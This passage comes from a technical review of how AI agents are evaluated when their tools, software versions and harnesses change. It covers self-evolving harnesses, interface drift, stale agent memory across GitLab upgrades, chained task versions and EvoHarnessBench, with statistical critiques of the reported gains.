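The environment stream moves from simulated science experiments to function calls and then to database queries. GEPA showed no forgetting here, because it added new sections to its prompt without changing the old ones. Its science score finished 7.5 points higher than it started. But the science block lowered its function-call score by 5.5 points before it had practised any function calls, which is negative forward transfer.

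Chen and colleagues report mostly negative effects on kinds of task the agent has not yet practised, but their stability measure counts only losses. The published averages imply that Meta-Harness was about 6 points above its starting score on database queries before it had seen any. Averaged over all four streams (of the other two, one changes the topic and one changes several things in turn), the three methods finished between 1.4 and 3.7 points above the original agent. Unlike EvoHarnessBench, these streams do not add tools as the agent works. Each also uses one fixed order of blocks, which can affect the result.

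### Two more favourable results

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had each model rewrite the harness it ran on. GPT-5.6 Sol started with 49 lines of code and improved them over five rounds, using 60 training tasks from each of five benchmarks. It gained about 5 points on held-out tasks from those benchmarks and an average of 12.5 points (95% interval 8.6 to 16.3) on five benchmarks it had never used.

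| Unused benchmark | Original harness | Evolved harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSWE | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 34.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| APEX-Agents | 49.6 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Claw-Eval | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.5 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent searches a large collection of documents. The original harness passed all command output to the model, so a broad search could exceed the model's input limit and end the run, which happened on 65 tasks. The evolved harness shortens long outputs, and it solved 57 of those tasks. The fix generalised, since the model found it on other benchmarks. But Codex, the engineer-built harness that Xu used for comparison, scored slightly higher than the evolved harness. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

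Xu's interval treats the five benchmarks as fixed. If they are a sample of unfamiliar benchmarks, there are only five observations, as with the five families of change in the calendar test, and the interval runs from about −18 to +43 points. This calculation is crude because one of the five values is extreme. The median gain, 0.6 points, is probably a better guess for a sixth benchmark than the mean.

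The same procedure lowered a weaker model's score. On held-out tasks from the five training benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 9.2 points lower than with its original harness. It had added code that deleted old messages, sometimes including the user's requests, when a conversation grew long. Runs then took longer, which Luna treated as a sign of useless repetition, so it cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

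In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept a population of harnesses instead of revising a single one. Their system tests small edits, keeps those that solve something new without losing much of what already worked, and can merge harnesses with different strengths. Using Claude Opus 4.8, they evolved a harness on 94 tasks from TerminalWorld, another command-line benchmark, and froze it. The score on the training subset rose from 50.5% to 100%. With one attempt at each of 41 held-out tasks, the agent solved 28, up from 25.

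The gain was much larger on WebArena-Infinity, a set of 1,260 tasks in ten simulated web applications. After evolving on 300 synthetic requests, a GPT-5.5 agent's score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, with rule-breaking runs counted as failures. The gain is too large to be due to chance, but the synthetic requests came from descriptions of the same ten applications. The starting point was also weak, because the original agent was a coding agent with browser control added. An existing browser harness scored 86.1% with the same model.

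### How much evidence is three extra tasks?

The TerminalWorld gain is 3/41, or 7.3 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.610 × 0.390 / 41 + 0.683 × 0.317 / 41) ≈ 0.105

and the 95% interval would run from about −13 to +28 points.

Both harnesses ran on the same tasks, however, so a paired analysis is better. Let b be the number of tasks that only the evolved harness solved, and c the number that only the original solved. Tasks with the same result under both harnesses don't show which is better. McNemar's test calculates the probability that chance alone would divide the remaining b + c tasks at least this unevenly.

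Zhang and colleagues report p = 0.45, which fits b = 5 and c = 2. The standard error is then

√(b + c − (b − c)²/41) / 41 ≈ 0.064

and the interval narrows to about −5 to +20 points. Even in the most favourable case, with three tasks gained and none lost, p would be 0.25. To get below 0.05, the evolved harness would have needed six gains with no losses, or ten gains with two losses. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the result suggestive.

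A second comparison, using GPT-5.5, is inconclusive. The score also rose by three tasks, from 20 to 23, but three of the original agent's failures were infrastructure errors. If it had solved those tasks, there would have been no gain.

A paired analysis needs every task's result under both harnesses, preferably from several attempts, because an agent that solves a task half the time will often get different results by chance. It also needs more tasks. If, in every 41 tasks, the evolved harness kept solving five that the original failed and failing two that the original solved, a test would need about 250 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the whole evolution would show whether the method reliably produces better harnesses or just happened to produce one. Xu did this three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the average scores on the original five benchmarks differed by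 less than a point.

### A frozen score and an online score

In deployment, the calendar assistant would be able to update its memory. If the calendar company renames `duration` to `length`, the deployed assistant can save the new name after the first task, while one with frozen memory has to rediscover it in every task. In the invented scores used earlier, the assistant solved 44 of 100 bookings with the renamed field before learning from any of them, and 78 afterwards. A frozen test at the moment of the change would give a score of 44, which is a poor forecast of the assistant's performance over the following month.

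Testing a frozen agent can also overstate how well it will perform if it keeps learning after deployment. After the first block of Chen and colleagues' workflow stream, GEPA was 15.5 points ahead on incomplete requests. A company that deployed that checkpoint and let it keep learning from complete requests would have lost most of that gain.

The objection that a frozen score doesn't predict performance in use is correct, but an online score can't replace the frozen score. An online score is the agent's success rate while it keeps learning, with each task scored before the agent learns from it. This score combines what the agent knew before the test, which the frozen score measures on its own, with how fast the agent learns during the test.

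A tester can measure performance with learning off and with learning on by copying each checkpoint. One copy attempts the held-out tasks with updates disabled. Other copies attempt them with learning on, each in a different order and with realistic user feedback. The tester then discards all the copies and the original agent continues its stream, so no test material enters its memory. The no-adaptation control should attempt the same tasks.

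## Changed tool interfaces: renamed parameters and upgraded software

Frozen-checkpoint studies mostly change the tasks and keep the tools the same. A software update usually changes the tools while the tasks stay the same. For example, office workers still need to schedule a 30-minute meeting, but the field for its length has a new name, or the button that opens the calendar has moved. Testers can imitate an update by editing the tool descriptions that a model reads, or they can install a newer release of real software. Editing lets them control each change, while a real release contains changes that nobody designed for the test.

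### Three edits to one calendar call

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) use "interface drift" to mean changes to what a model reads about its tools while the tools keep doing the same job. They test edits to a tool's description, its schema (the list of fields it accepts) and the list of available tools.

Suppose a user asks the calendar assistant to schedule a 30-minute budget review at 10:00. Before any edit to the tool's interface, the right call is `create_event(title="Budget review", start="10:00", duration=30)`.

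| Edit | What the assistant now sees | Right call |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The text for `create_event` includes an outdated example with `minutes=30` | Unchanged |
| Schema | `length` replaces `duration` | The same call with `length=30` |
| Candidate tools | A new tool, `create_reminder`, "adds an item to the calendar at a set time" | Unchanged |

The researchers applied all three edits to 300 examples from DICE-BENCH and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In DICE-BENCH, the details of a request are scattered over a conversation between several people, while the BFCL requests are mostly simpler. The researchers added one tool to each DICE-BENCH example and three to each BFCL example. Their main model, the small, open Qwen3.5-9B, chose the right call in 71.7% of the edited DICE-BENCH examples and 58.0% of the edited BFCL ones.

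Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested each edit separately on DICE-BENCH. Editing the descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, editing the schemas by 0.7, and adding the extra tool by 4.7. All three together lowered it by 5.0 points, from 76.3% to 71.3%. They conclude that, at least on these examples, a growing tool list deserves more attention than small changes of wording.

Two features of the test limit that conclusion. First, every DICE-BENCH example originally offered exactly one tool, so the extra tool created a choice where there had been none. Adding a tool to an assistant that already has forty may have little effect. Second, renaming does little harm here because the model reads the current field names just before each call and has no persistent state that could contradict them. Renaming would do more harm to an assistant with a saved script that still uses `duration`,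 but this test doesn't measure how much more.

### Repairing a call without seeing the answer

The researchers also tested a repair step, SchemaShield-Lite. After the model makes a call, ordinary code checks that the tool exists, that the required fields are present and that the arguments have the right structure. If the call fails a check, the model gets one more try, with the conversation, the current tool description, the failed call and a list of errors, such as a missing `length` field. If the failed call named no tool, the model must first choose one from the visible list.

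In the main experiment, the repair step doesn't receive the name of the tool that the benchmark counts as correct. Naming `create_event` would remove the difficulty that the extra tool introduces, which is choosing between `create_event` and `create_reminder`. A deployed assistant wouldn't have that information either.

| | DICE-BENCH (300 examples) | BFCL (200 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the edits | 71.7% | 58.0% |
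| Accuracy after repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Failures that the edits caused | 22 | 45 |
| Of these, repaired | 19 | 33 |

After repair, accuracy on DICE-BENCH was about five points higher than in the separate runs before any edit. Before the edits, the model had already failed 10 of the 29 examples that repair fixed on DICE-BENCH and 12 of the 45 it fixed on BFCL. Because the rise in accuracy includes these examples, the last two rows of the table are a better measure of recovery.

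Retrying without new information explains little of the gain. In another set of runs, such a retry raised accuracy from 71.3% to 72.7% on DICE-BENCH and from 59.0% to 61.0% on BFCL, compared with 81.3% and 79.5% for the repair step. The error messages probably account for most of the difference, although the repair call also had a larger token budget than the original call.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues observed no case in which repair broke a correct call. The design almost guarantees this, since repair runs only on calls that fail the check, and those are nearly always wrong already. But the design can't catch a well-formed call that is wrong, such as one with the wrong start time. Such calls accounted for only 2 of the 22 failures on DICE-BENCH and none of the 45 on BFCL.

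The results also depend on the model. On BFCL, a larger Qwen model recovered 33 of 38 failures, but Llama-4-Scout recovered only 1 of 11, because it often left out the tool's name. GPT-4o-mini had little to recover, since the edits had lowered its score by only 2.5 points.

None of these scores are really held-out, because the researchers developed the method partly in response to results on the same benchmarks. An earlier version of the repair step, which gave up when the model named no tool, reached 78.0% and 72.5%. The researchers then added the second choice of tool. They also raised the token limit after long DICE-BENCH conversations produced truncated repairs.

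### When every call still works

Some updates cause no invalid calls. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 documented changes in real upgrades of Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. After one of these changes, Python's `sum()` returns a slightly more accurate total, which no longer matches the totals in a stored ledger. Models had to repair old programs so that they still worked correctly on the new version, without seeing the tests used to judge their repairs.

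The researchers then tested how many wrong repairs a company's own check would let through. A check on typical inputs passed 41% of them. Adding one input, written from the release notes to trigger the change, cut this to 6.5%. These figures cover every wrong repair on a menu the researchers had assembled, so they don't measure how often a model would choose one. When models wrote whole programs instead, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs passing the check from 51.7% to 11.4% for the open model gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5.6-luna, which produced few wrong programs, the share fell less, from 71.3% to 48.1%.

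Any test of an updated tool needs cases in which the change would affect the result. If a calendar company changes the time zone in which it stores meetings without announcing it, a hundred bookings between people in one office may all look correct, so the test needs to include a guest in another time zone.

### Upgrading GitLab under an agent's old notes

In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) tested agents whose persistent state came from an older version of GitLab, a web application for managing software projects. They let each agent work through the 180 tasks in WebArena-Verified that use only GitLab, running version 15.7, and saved its state. They then followed GitLab's official upgrade procedure to move the same projects, issues and users to versions 16.11 and 18.9.

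The researchers ran every agent twice on each newer version, once with empty memory and once with the state saved on version 15.7. In the second run, they restored that state before every task and discarded any lasting updates afterwards. All agents used GPT-5.3 Codex. Besides ReasoningBank, the researchers tested Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which stores reusable workflows as text, and their own system, SKILL.nb, which stores workflows as notebooks that mix instructions with code.

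| Tasks solved (%) | 16.11, empty start | 16.11, state from 15.7 | 18.9, empty start | 18.9, state from 15.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 48.3 | 33.9 | 48.9 | 34.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 51.7 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| SKILL.nb | 61.7 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 61.7 |

Every agent that started with an empty memory did better on the newer versions than on 15.7, so the newer versions weren't harder. El Hattami and colleagues inspected the logs and found that the old memories often contained details of the old pages, such as identifiers for particular buttons.

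For example, GitLab 15.7 has no button for a project's history, so an agent has to click a link that reads "48 Commits". Version 16.11 adds a History button, and version 18.9 has it in a different place. A SKILL.nb workflow stores the purpose of each step, written instructions and sometimes code, together with checks to run before and after the step. If the code for the old link fails its check, the agent can follow the written instructions, or fall back on the bare purpose of opening the commit history. (SKILL.nb also has thresholds for retiring workflows that need too many repairs, which raise the same problems as alarms for outdated skills.)

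The agents that started empty could keep what they learned from task to task on the new version, while the agents with old state had to discard it. AWM's loss of 14.4 points on version 18.9 therefore combines the harm from outdated notes with the missed benefit of learning on the new version. Separating the two requires a third run that starts with empty memory and discards lasting updates. The study included CodeAct, an agent without persistent state, which solved 31.2% of GitLab tasks on the original version. It didn't run CodeAct after the upgrade, so the results don't rule out that outdated notes were worse than up-to-date ones but still better than none.

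The agents had also built their state on these same tasks. Only the GitLab version was new, so the results give little evidence about new tasks on an upgraded site. SKILL.nb's near-perfect stability is also less certain than it looks. Treating the two runs on version 18.9 as separate samples of 180 tasks gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −10 to +11 points. A paired analysis would probably narrow this, but a loss of a few points remains possible.

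### Chains of versions

An agent in use will face a series of updates, each affecting the next. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) model this in *EvoArena* with Terminal-Bench-Evo. They wrote up to four successive changes to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench. After removing four faulty versions, they had 352 changed versions, or 441 task instances including the originals.

In one chain, the goal is always to publish a page called `hello.html` on port 8080. Later versions change how the agent must deploy the page, where the file belongs, who may access it and which branch of the repository to use. Each version starts from the environment of the previous one, so earlier changes still apply unless a later one replaces them. Nothing changes while the agent is working, and each version has its own instructions. About half of the changes concern inputs, outputs or file formats, often just the required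 output path.

The researchers report two scores. Step accuracy is the share of all versions that the agent solves. Chain accuracy is the share of chains in which it solves every version. If an agent solves 80% of versions, failures are independent and each chain has five versions, its expected chain accuracy is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

Failures are unlikely to be independent, because all versions in a chain share the same underlying task. An agent that can't configure a web server for the first version will probably struggle with the fourth. If an agent solves 95% of versions in half of the chains and 65% in the other half, step accuracy is still 80%, but expected chain accuracy rises to (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵)/2, or about 44%. At the same step accuracy, chain accuracy would be 80% if the agent failed every version of one task in five and solved everything else, and zero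 if it failed exactly one version in every chain.

The actual results show this clustering. GPT-5.5 had a step accuracy of 62.8%, which would give a chain accuracy of about 10% if failures were independent, but its chain accuracy was 31.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer versions (53.8%) but completed more chains (39.3%). A company that needs one workflow to keep working through a series of updates might reasonably prefer Gemini, while one with many unrelated jobs might prefer GPT-5.5.

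Average accuracy across eight models fell from 43.6% on steps to 21.5% on chains, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that agents struggle with persistent change. Some of this drop would occur even if the tasks never changed. An agent that attempted the same task five times, and got credit only if it succeeded every time, would also score lower than on single attempts. The fair comparison is with five runs of the original version. Step accuracy also pools the original and changed versions. Reporting the two separately would show whether the changes made the tasks harder.

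A small change in the number of versions solved can also change chain accuracy a lot. The researchers added EvoMem, a memory that records what changed in an agent's notes and why. With it, GPT-5.5's step accuracy rose by 2.3 points and its chain accuracy by 13.7. That is about 12 more complete chains from a net gain of about 10 solved versions. This can happen because fixing the only failure in a chain completes it, whereas a new failure in a chain that was already incomplete doesn't lower chain accuracy. Without EvoMem, the agent had no persistent memory, so the comparison doesn't show whether the record of changes helped more than ordinary notes would have.

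Chain accuracies from different benchmarks may not be comparable. EvoArena's software benchmark, SWE-Chain-Evo, instead counts how many steps the agent solves before its first failure and divides by the length of the chain. With five steps, 80% accuracy and independent failures, this gives

(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵)/5 ≈ 0.54.

The same agent would score 33% by one definition and 54% by the other.

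### Keeping changed tasks solvable

A change can accidentally make a task impossible. If the calendar company removes `find_room` and no other tool lists rooms, every agent will fail to book a room with a projector. The task then doesn't measure adaptation unless the tester made it impossible on purpose and gives credit for refusing.

Even a few broken tasks can distort the results. Had the four faulty versions stayed in Terminal-Bench-Evo, they would have lowered step accuracy by at most 0.9 points but chain accuracy by up to 4.5 points, because each would have made a whole chain impossible to complete. Xu and colleagues guard against this by requiring a reference solution to pass the tests for each version. Human experts wrote or corrected the solution where the automatic one was unreliable.

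Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, automated more of the process. Their program, ProEvolve, represents a system as a graph. The nodes are pieces of information, such as a user's ID or the items in an order, and the edges are relations or tools that lead from one piece to another. A language model proposes a change to this graph, which may add a capability, add a shortcut between distant pieces of information, or remove something. The program then works through these steps:

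1. It updates the tools, data and tests to match the new graph.
2. It checks that the graph is still consistent, that the code runs and passes its tests, and that the change does what the proposal intended.
3. It picks a connected part of the new graph as the basis for a task and creates the records that the task needs.
4. It walks through the task with the available tools, and saves the facts found at each stage as the criteria for success.

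In the calendar example, ProEvolve could still generate a task about projectors if `list_rooms` led to each room's equipment, but it would have no basis for one if no route to the equipment remained. Scoring by facts also lets an agent solve a task differently from the reference solution, which is useful after a change that adds shortcuts.

ProEvolve turned one online shop into 200 versions with 3,000 tasks, and one airline-booking system into 20 versions with 300 tasks. Li and colleagues found no faults in the tool code of 96.0% of shop versions and 86.7% of airline versions, and removed the faulty ones before making further changes. A language model also rated a sample of the tasks. Its average rating for the feasibility of moving from one stage to the next was 4.50 out of 5 for the shop and 4.06 for the airline. Such ratings are weaker evidence than a reference solution that passes a test.

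Generating tasks from the changed system keeps them solvable but makes scores harder to compare. GPT-5 completed 56% of task stages in the original shop, 77% after the added shortcuts and 45% after the removals. Its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6 after the removals. Li and colleagues describe these differences as counterfactual measurements of the agent's abilities. But each version has its own tasks, so some of the rise to 77% may come from easier tasks. A tester could avoid this by using a common set of tasks that are possible in every version, and using the generated tasks only to test new capabilities.

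Li and colleagues also gave agents records of their work on an earlier version. Most then made fewer tool calls but succeeded no more often, or even less often. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the raw record and worse with a summary of it, perhaps because the summary contained overly general claims about which tools were available.

### What to hold out

The right holdout depends on the claim.

| Held out | Calendar example | Claim it can support |
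|---|---|---|
| New names | Developers practise with `length`, and the test uses `span` | The assistant copes with renamed fields |
| New types of edit | Developers practise with renamed fields, and the test replaces `duration` with an end time | It copes with some edits outside its preparation |
| New tools | `create_reminder` appears beside an unchanged `create_event` | It still chooses the right tool from a longer list |
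| A later real release | The calendar company's next version, exactly as published | It copes with that update to that product |

Renaming is one kind of change, however many new names a test uses. Adding tools an agent doesn't need tests whether it can ignore them. This is different from testing whether it can use new tools when the old ones stay the same, as in EvoHarnessBench.

Synthetic edits can be realistic. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared theirs with 11 entries in the public change logs of Notion and Stripe. Six matched their description or schema edits, three resembled their extra tools, and two were larger reorganisations that their test doesn't cover. Because the sample was small and hand-picked, the comparison can show that such edits occur, but not how often.

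Testing on a real release ensures that the changes are realistic for one product. However, a release brings many changes at once, which makes a failure harder to explain, and results from 180 tasks on one GitLab upgrade are evidence about that upgrade only. The model may also know the release already. El Hattami and colleagues suggest that newer GitLab versions may match what recent models saw in training. *Accepted but Wrong*, by contrast, uses an SQLite release that came out on 9 October 2026, after the models' likely training cutoff.

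The cleanest holdout is a software release that doesn't exist yet. A tester can save the assistant's state and finalize the tasks today, then wait for the calendar company's next update and install it with a copy of the same data. The tester should then run a reference solution to check that each task is still possible. The assistant attempts the tasks with its saved state and with an empty one, under the same rules for saving what it learns. If it gets the release notes, the test covers only updates that the company announces and describes correctly.

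## EvoHarnessBench: when tools, skills and helper agents are added

A calendar company can also add new tools without changing the existing ones. The assistant's saved scripts still run and its notes are still true, but `create_event` is now one of forty tools instead of one of fifteen. *EvoHarnessBench*, built mostly by researchers at the software company Salesforce, tests how agents cope when a harness grows like this. The additions are tools, skills (here, written procedures that an agent can look up) or specialist agents to which a lead agent hands parts of a task.

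### Turning a fixed benchmark into a growing one

The researchers wrote no new tasks. They took 802 from two existing benchmarks: EnterpriseOps-Gym, which covers office work such as email, HR and customer service, and Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks call for many kinds of software. Each task comes with an automatic check of the result and a list of the tools it requires. The researchers then made the tools available in stages:

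1. Count how many tasks require each tool.
2. Rank the tools from most to least used, and cut the ranking into stages.
3. Release the most used tools first, and never alter or withdraw a tool afterwards.
4. Assign each task to the first stage at which all its tools are available.

If r(c) is the stage at which tool c appears, and C is the set of tools that a task requires, the task belongs to stage

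t = max r(c), taken over every c in C.

Suppose 80 calendar tasks require `create_event`, 30 require `find_room` and 5 require `share_calendar`, and each stage releases one tool, in that order. Booking a meeting in a free room requires `create_event` and `find_room`, so it belongs to stage max(1, 2) = 2. Booking a meeting and sharing the calendar with a visitor requires `create_event` and `share_calendar`, so it belongs to stage max(1, 3) = 3. Every task is possible when it first appears and requires at least one tool released at that stage.

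Under this rule, a single rare tool is enough to delay a task, so tasks that require many tools tend to arrive late. If an agent scores worse on later groups, the cause may be longer tasks rather than trouble with new tools.

One of the real streams, about calendars, grows from 17 tools to 24 and then 28 over three stages, which have 41, 14 and 6 tasks. By the end, 79% of the available tools are irrelevant to the average task. In the tool stream from Agents' Last Exam, which grows to 178 tools, the figure is 98%.

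Skills and specialists took more work, because the original benchmarks don't list them. To make skills for the office tasks, the researchers moved step-by-step procedures from the agent's standing instructions into a library. They linked a procedure to a task if the procedure contained names or values from the task's final check. To make specialists, they grouped tools by what the tools act on, so that one specialist handles user records and another handles email. The lead agent has no tools of its own, so it has to delegate.

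EvoHarnessBench has nine streams of tools, four of skills and four of specialists. Together, the 17 streams contain 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialists. Many tasks appear in more than one kind of stream.

### Fresh agents and a larger harness

The benchmark has two modes. At each stage of deployment evaluation, a fresh agent with no persistent state attempts the held-out tasks from that stage and all earlier ones. In self-evolving evaluation, the agent practises on about 30% of each stage's tasks, carries its memories, prompts or code forward, and is scored on the other 70%.

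The fresh agent in the main results is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5. As its harness grew, it did worse on earlier tasks, even though the model was the same and everything those tasks required was still available. The researchers call this harness-induced forgetting and report drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for specialists. The term is slightly odd, since the comparison is between fresh agents with shorter and longer lists of options, and neither has earlier experience to lose.

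These drops are almost certainly proportions of the earlier score. Codex solved fewer than one in ten tasks in the specialist setting, so its score there couldn't have fallen by that many percentage points. The paper's summary table puts the largest forgetting at 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialists. These figures are all smaller than the headline drops, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two sets.

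The most severe forgetting in the benchmark, the 34.7% loss, occurred on Agents' Last Exam, where Codex with the growing pool of specialists solved 4.2% of 63 held-out tasks, or between two and three per run. If the loss was calculated from pooled pass rates, Codex solved at most about four of the earlier tasks when they were introduced (2.6/0.653 ≈ 4), so the loss amounts to one or two tasks.

A good part of the 13.8% drop for skills may be due to chance, because GPT-5 agents opened almost none of the available skills at the final stage of the office streams. Unread skills can affect an agent only by lengthening the list of titles.

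To see how added specialists might do harm, the researchers compared which specialists the lead agent called in the early and late stages. The selection changed by 13% on tasks that the agent still solved and by 25% on tasks that it no longer solved. The agent rarely switched to a new specialist. More often, it stopped calling one that had contributed to the earlier success. A longer list could plausibly do harm this way, but an unreliable agent would produce much the same pattern without any additions, because its failed runs would differ from its successful ones. Running the early stage again with the same specialists would show how much change to expect from chance.

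### More tools, higher scores and lower scores

In another comparison, extra tools helped. Codex solved 26.0% of office tasks when it had only the hand-picked tools that each task requires, and 30.2% when it had every tool released so far, although it then used many more tokens. This does not contradict the 12.1% drop, which is measured against a different baseline, the full set of tools available when each task was introduced.

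Invented scores for the first 100 tasks in a calendar stream show how both can be true:

| Tools available to a fresh agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Only those the task requires | 26 |
| All 17 tools from stage 1 | 34 |
| All 28 tools from stage 3 | 30 |

With the full set of 28 tools, the agent completes four more tasks than in the first row and four fewer, or 12%, than in the second. The first comparison is relevant to a company deciding whether to filter the tool list for each request, and the second to a company about to add 11 tools to a working product.

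The researchers suggest that extra tools help, even when a task doesn't require them, because a larger set gives the agent more ways to act, although it also means more searching. The list of required tools probably describes one route to the answer, and an agent on another route may benefit from a lookup tool that the list omits. In that case, the hand-picked set makes searching easier but also limits the agent.

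A growing tool set doesn't always cause this loss, either. AutoGen, a different agent system also run without memory, did 2.3% better on earlier office tasks after the tools were added.

### Carrying experience forward

On the office tasks, agents that kept their experience clearly improved. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved.

| Office tasks | Tools | Skills | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
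| Fresh agent, only what the task requires | 26.0 | 18.9 | 6.5 |
| Fresh agent, everything released so far | 30.2 | 18.9 | 8.8 |
| Best agent with carried state | 38.6 | 24.1 | 18.5 |

MemToolAgent, which turns each practice task into a short reflection on what worked, had the best result for tools. It beat the fresh agent by 8.4 points, or about 38 of the 455 held-out tasks that the appendix lists, which is hard to attribute to chance. ReasoningBank reached 36.9%, Meta-Harness 35.2%, and a memory of complete, unedited records 33.0%.

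GEPA was the best method for skills, and Meta-Harness was the best for specialists. MemToolAgent's result for skills is unclear, because the main table gives it 19.6% on the office tasks and an appendix table gives it 4.4%. At 19.6% it did no harm, but at 4.4% it lost three-quarters of the fresh agent's score. The researchers cite the lower figure as evidence that lessons about tools can mislead an agent that needs skills, but that conclusion can't be drawn until someone explains why the two tables differ.

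Adding detail to memory didn't always help. When the researchers added tool descriptions to ReasoningBank's lessons, its score fell from 36.9% to 30.3%, about the same as having no memory. The descriptions were still correct because the tools never changed, whereas in the GitLab upgrade, old notes may have failed because they described pages that had changed. The tool descriptions may have crowded out more useful lessons or duplicated what the agent could already see.

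On Agents' Last Exam, most methods failed to beat the fresh agent. When tools were added, most scored close to or below it. When skills were added, the fresh agent solved 8.3% of tasks, and only one of six methods did better, at 9.3%. When specialists were added, the fresh agent solved 4.2%, GEPA 6.3%, and Meta-Harness, which had more than doubled the score on office tasks, 3.2%. None of these differences is large. On 63 tasks, GEPA's two-point lead over the fresh agent is about one task.

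### Keeping old abilities and learning new ones

EvoHarnessBench also reports that agents which kept their earlier abilities often learned less from new material. With growing tools on Agents' Last Exam, GEPA and Meta-Harness both had positive backward transfer, but forward transfer was −28.5% for GEPA and −11.1% for Meta-Harness. Forward transfer here measures how practice at a stage changes the score on that stage's held-out tasks, so the practice made the agents worse at the kind of task they were practising.

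One reason might be that prompts and harness code apply to every task, so an edit that helps on a few practice tasks can hurt performance on others. A method can also protect old abilities by rejecting edits, as Meta-Harness did in Chen and colleagues' workflow stream, and so learn little new.

Part of the trade-off may come from how the two measures are calculated, though. For tasks introduced at a middle stage, forward transfer is the score after practice minus the score before it, and backward transfer is the final score minus the score after practice. A low score after practice therefore lowers forward transfer and raises backward transfer. Suppose an agent solves 40% of a group before practice, 30% afterwards and 38% at the end. Forward transfer is −10 points and backward transfer is +8. The agent's score dipped temporarily and finished two points below where it started, so these figures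 don't show that it learns badly but retains well. An unlucky run straight after practice would give the same result.

How much this matters depends on the overlap. According to the appendix, the five tool stages from Agents' Last Exam have 52, 8, 8, 8 and 28 held-out tasks. The last four stages count towards forward transfer and the first four towards backward transfer. The three middle stages count towards both, and their 24 tasks make up nearly half of those behind forward transfer and about a third of those behind backward transfer. The arithmetic could account for some of the pattern but probably not all of it. Publishing all three scores for each group would show how much it accounts for.

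In at least one case, no trade-off appeared. When specialists were added on the office tasks, GEPA had positive forward and backward transfer. Its forward transfer averaged +14.3%, but it was positive for some kinds of office work and negative for others.

### Is it breadth or change?

An agent that learns while its harness grows may struggle to find useful lessons among many irrelevant tools, and its lessons from the early stages may not suit the later ones. To separate these two difficulties, the researchers changed what the agent could see during practice. In one control, each practice task came with only the tools it required, which removed the irrelevant ones. In the other, the full final set was available from the first stage, which kept the irrelevant tools but removed the growth. In every version, the agent worked through the tasks in the same order and took the same test with the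 growing set.

| Available during practice | Tools: MemToolAgent | Hours | Specialists: Meta-Harness | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A growing set | 38.6% | 23.9 | 18.5% | 17.9 |
| Only what each task requires | 39.1% | 17.9 | 19.4% | 15.0 |
| The full final set throughout | 37.9% | 28.6 | 20.3% | 17.4 |

MemToolAgent's score fell slightly when staged growth was removed, from 38.6% to 37.9%, or about three tasks out of 455. Repeated runs of the same agent varied by about one point, so there is no sign that growth made the tools harder to learn. Limiting practice to the required tools raised the score by half a point, which is also within the noise, but it cut learning time by a quarter. The larger tool set did seem to hurt the memory of unedited records, whose score rose from 33.0% to 35.3% under the same limit.

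For specialists, Meta-Harness gained 1.8 points when the full pool was available throughout, and the researchers conclude that the changing sequence is an important source of difficulty. The gain amounts to fewer than three of the 148 held-out tasks and is smaller than the 2.5-point variation between repeated runs, so the conclusion may be right but needs a larger test.

The effect of skills depends on the measure. When GEPA practised with only the required skills, its average score with partial credit rose from 61.0 to 63.1, but the share of tasks it solved completely fell from 24.1% to 23.0%. The paper's opening figure presents skills as the clearest case of a growing harness making adaptation harder, with a loss of 3.3%. That loss matches the partial-credit scores, whereas the share of solved tasks would support the opposite conclusion.

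None of these controls tests for harness-induced forgetting. A fresh agent has never seen the smaller harness, so the change itself can't hurt it, and any real loss must come from the longer list. The benchmark therefore gives some evidence that a longer list can hurt an agent without memory, but very little evidence that adding to the harness hurts an agent that has memory.

### Additions only

That last result is less surprising because the changes are mild. *EvoHarnessBench* never renames, replaces or retires anything, so the instructions in a lesson from stage 1 still work at stage 5, even if the lesson has become less useful. Tools also arrive in order of popularity, which the researchers could calculate only because they had all the tasks in advance. In practice, a calendar company might well release a new tool that half of its customers use the next day. The researchers mention replacement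 and retirement as future work, and both would test stored experience much harder.

The labels for skills are also approximate. They rely on keyword matches, which the researchers say don't guarantee that a skill is necessary or sufficient for a task. For Agents' Last Exam, the researchers wrote a small catalogue of procedures themselves and matched it to tasks by wording and software names. They removed nothing from the original task instructions, so an agent could often manage without opening the catalogue. "Only the required skills" is therefore a less precise condition than "only the required tools".

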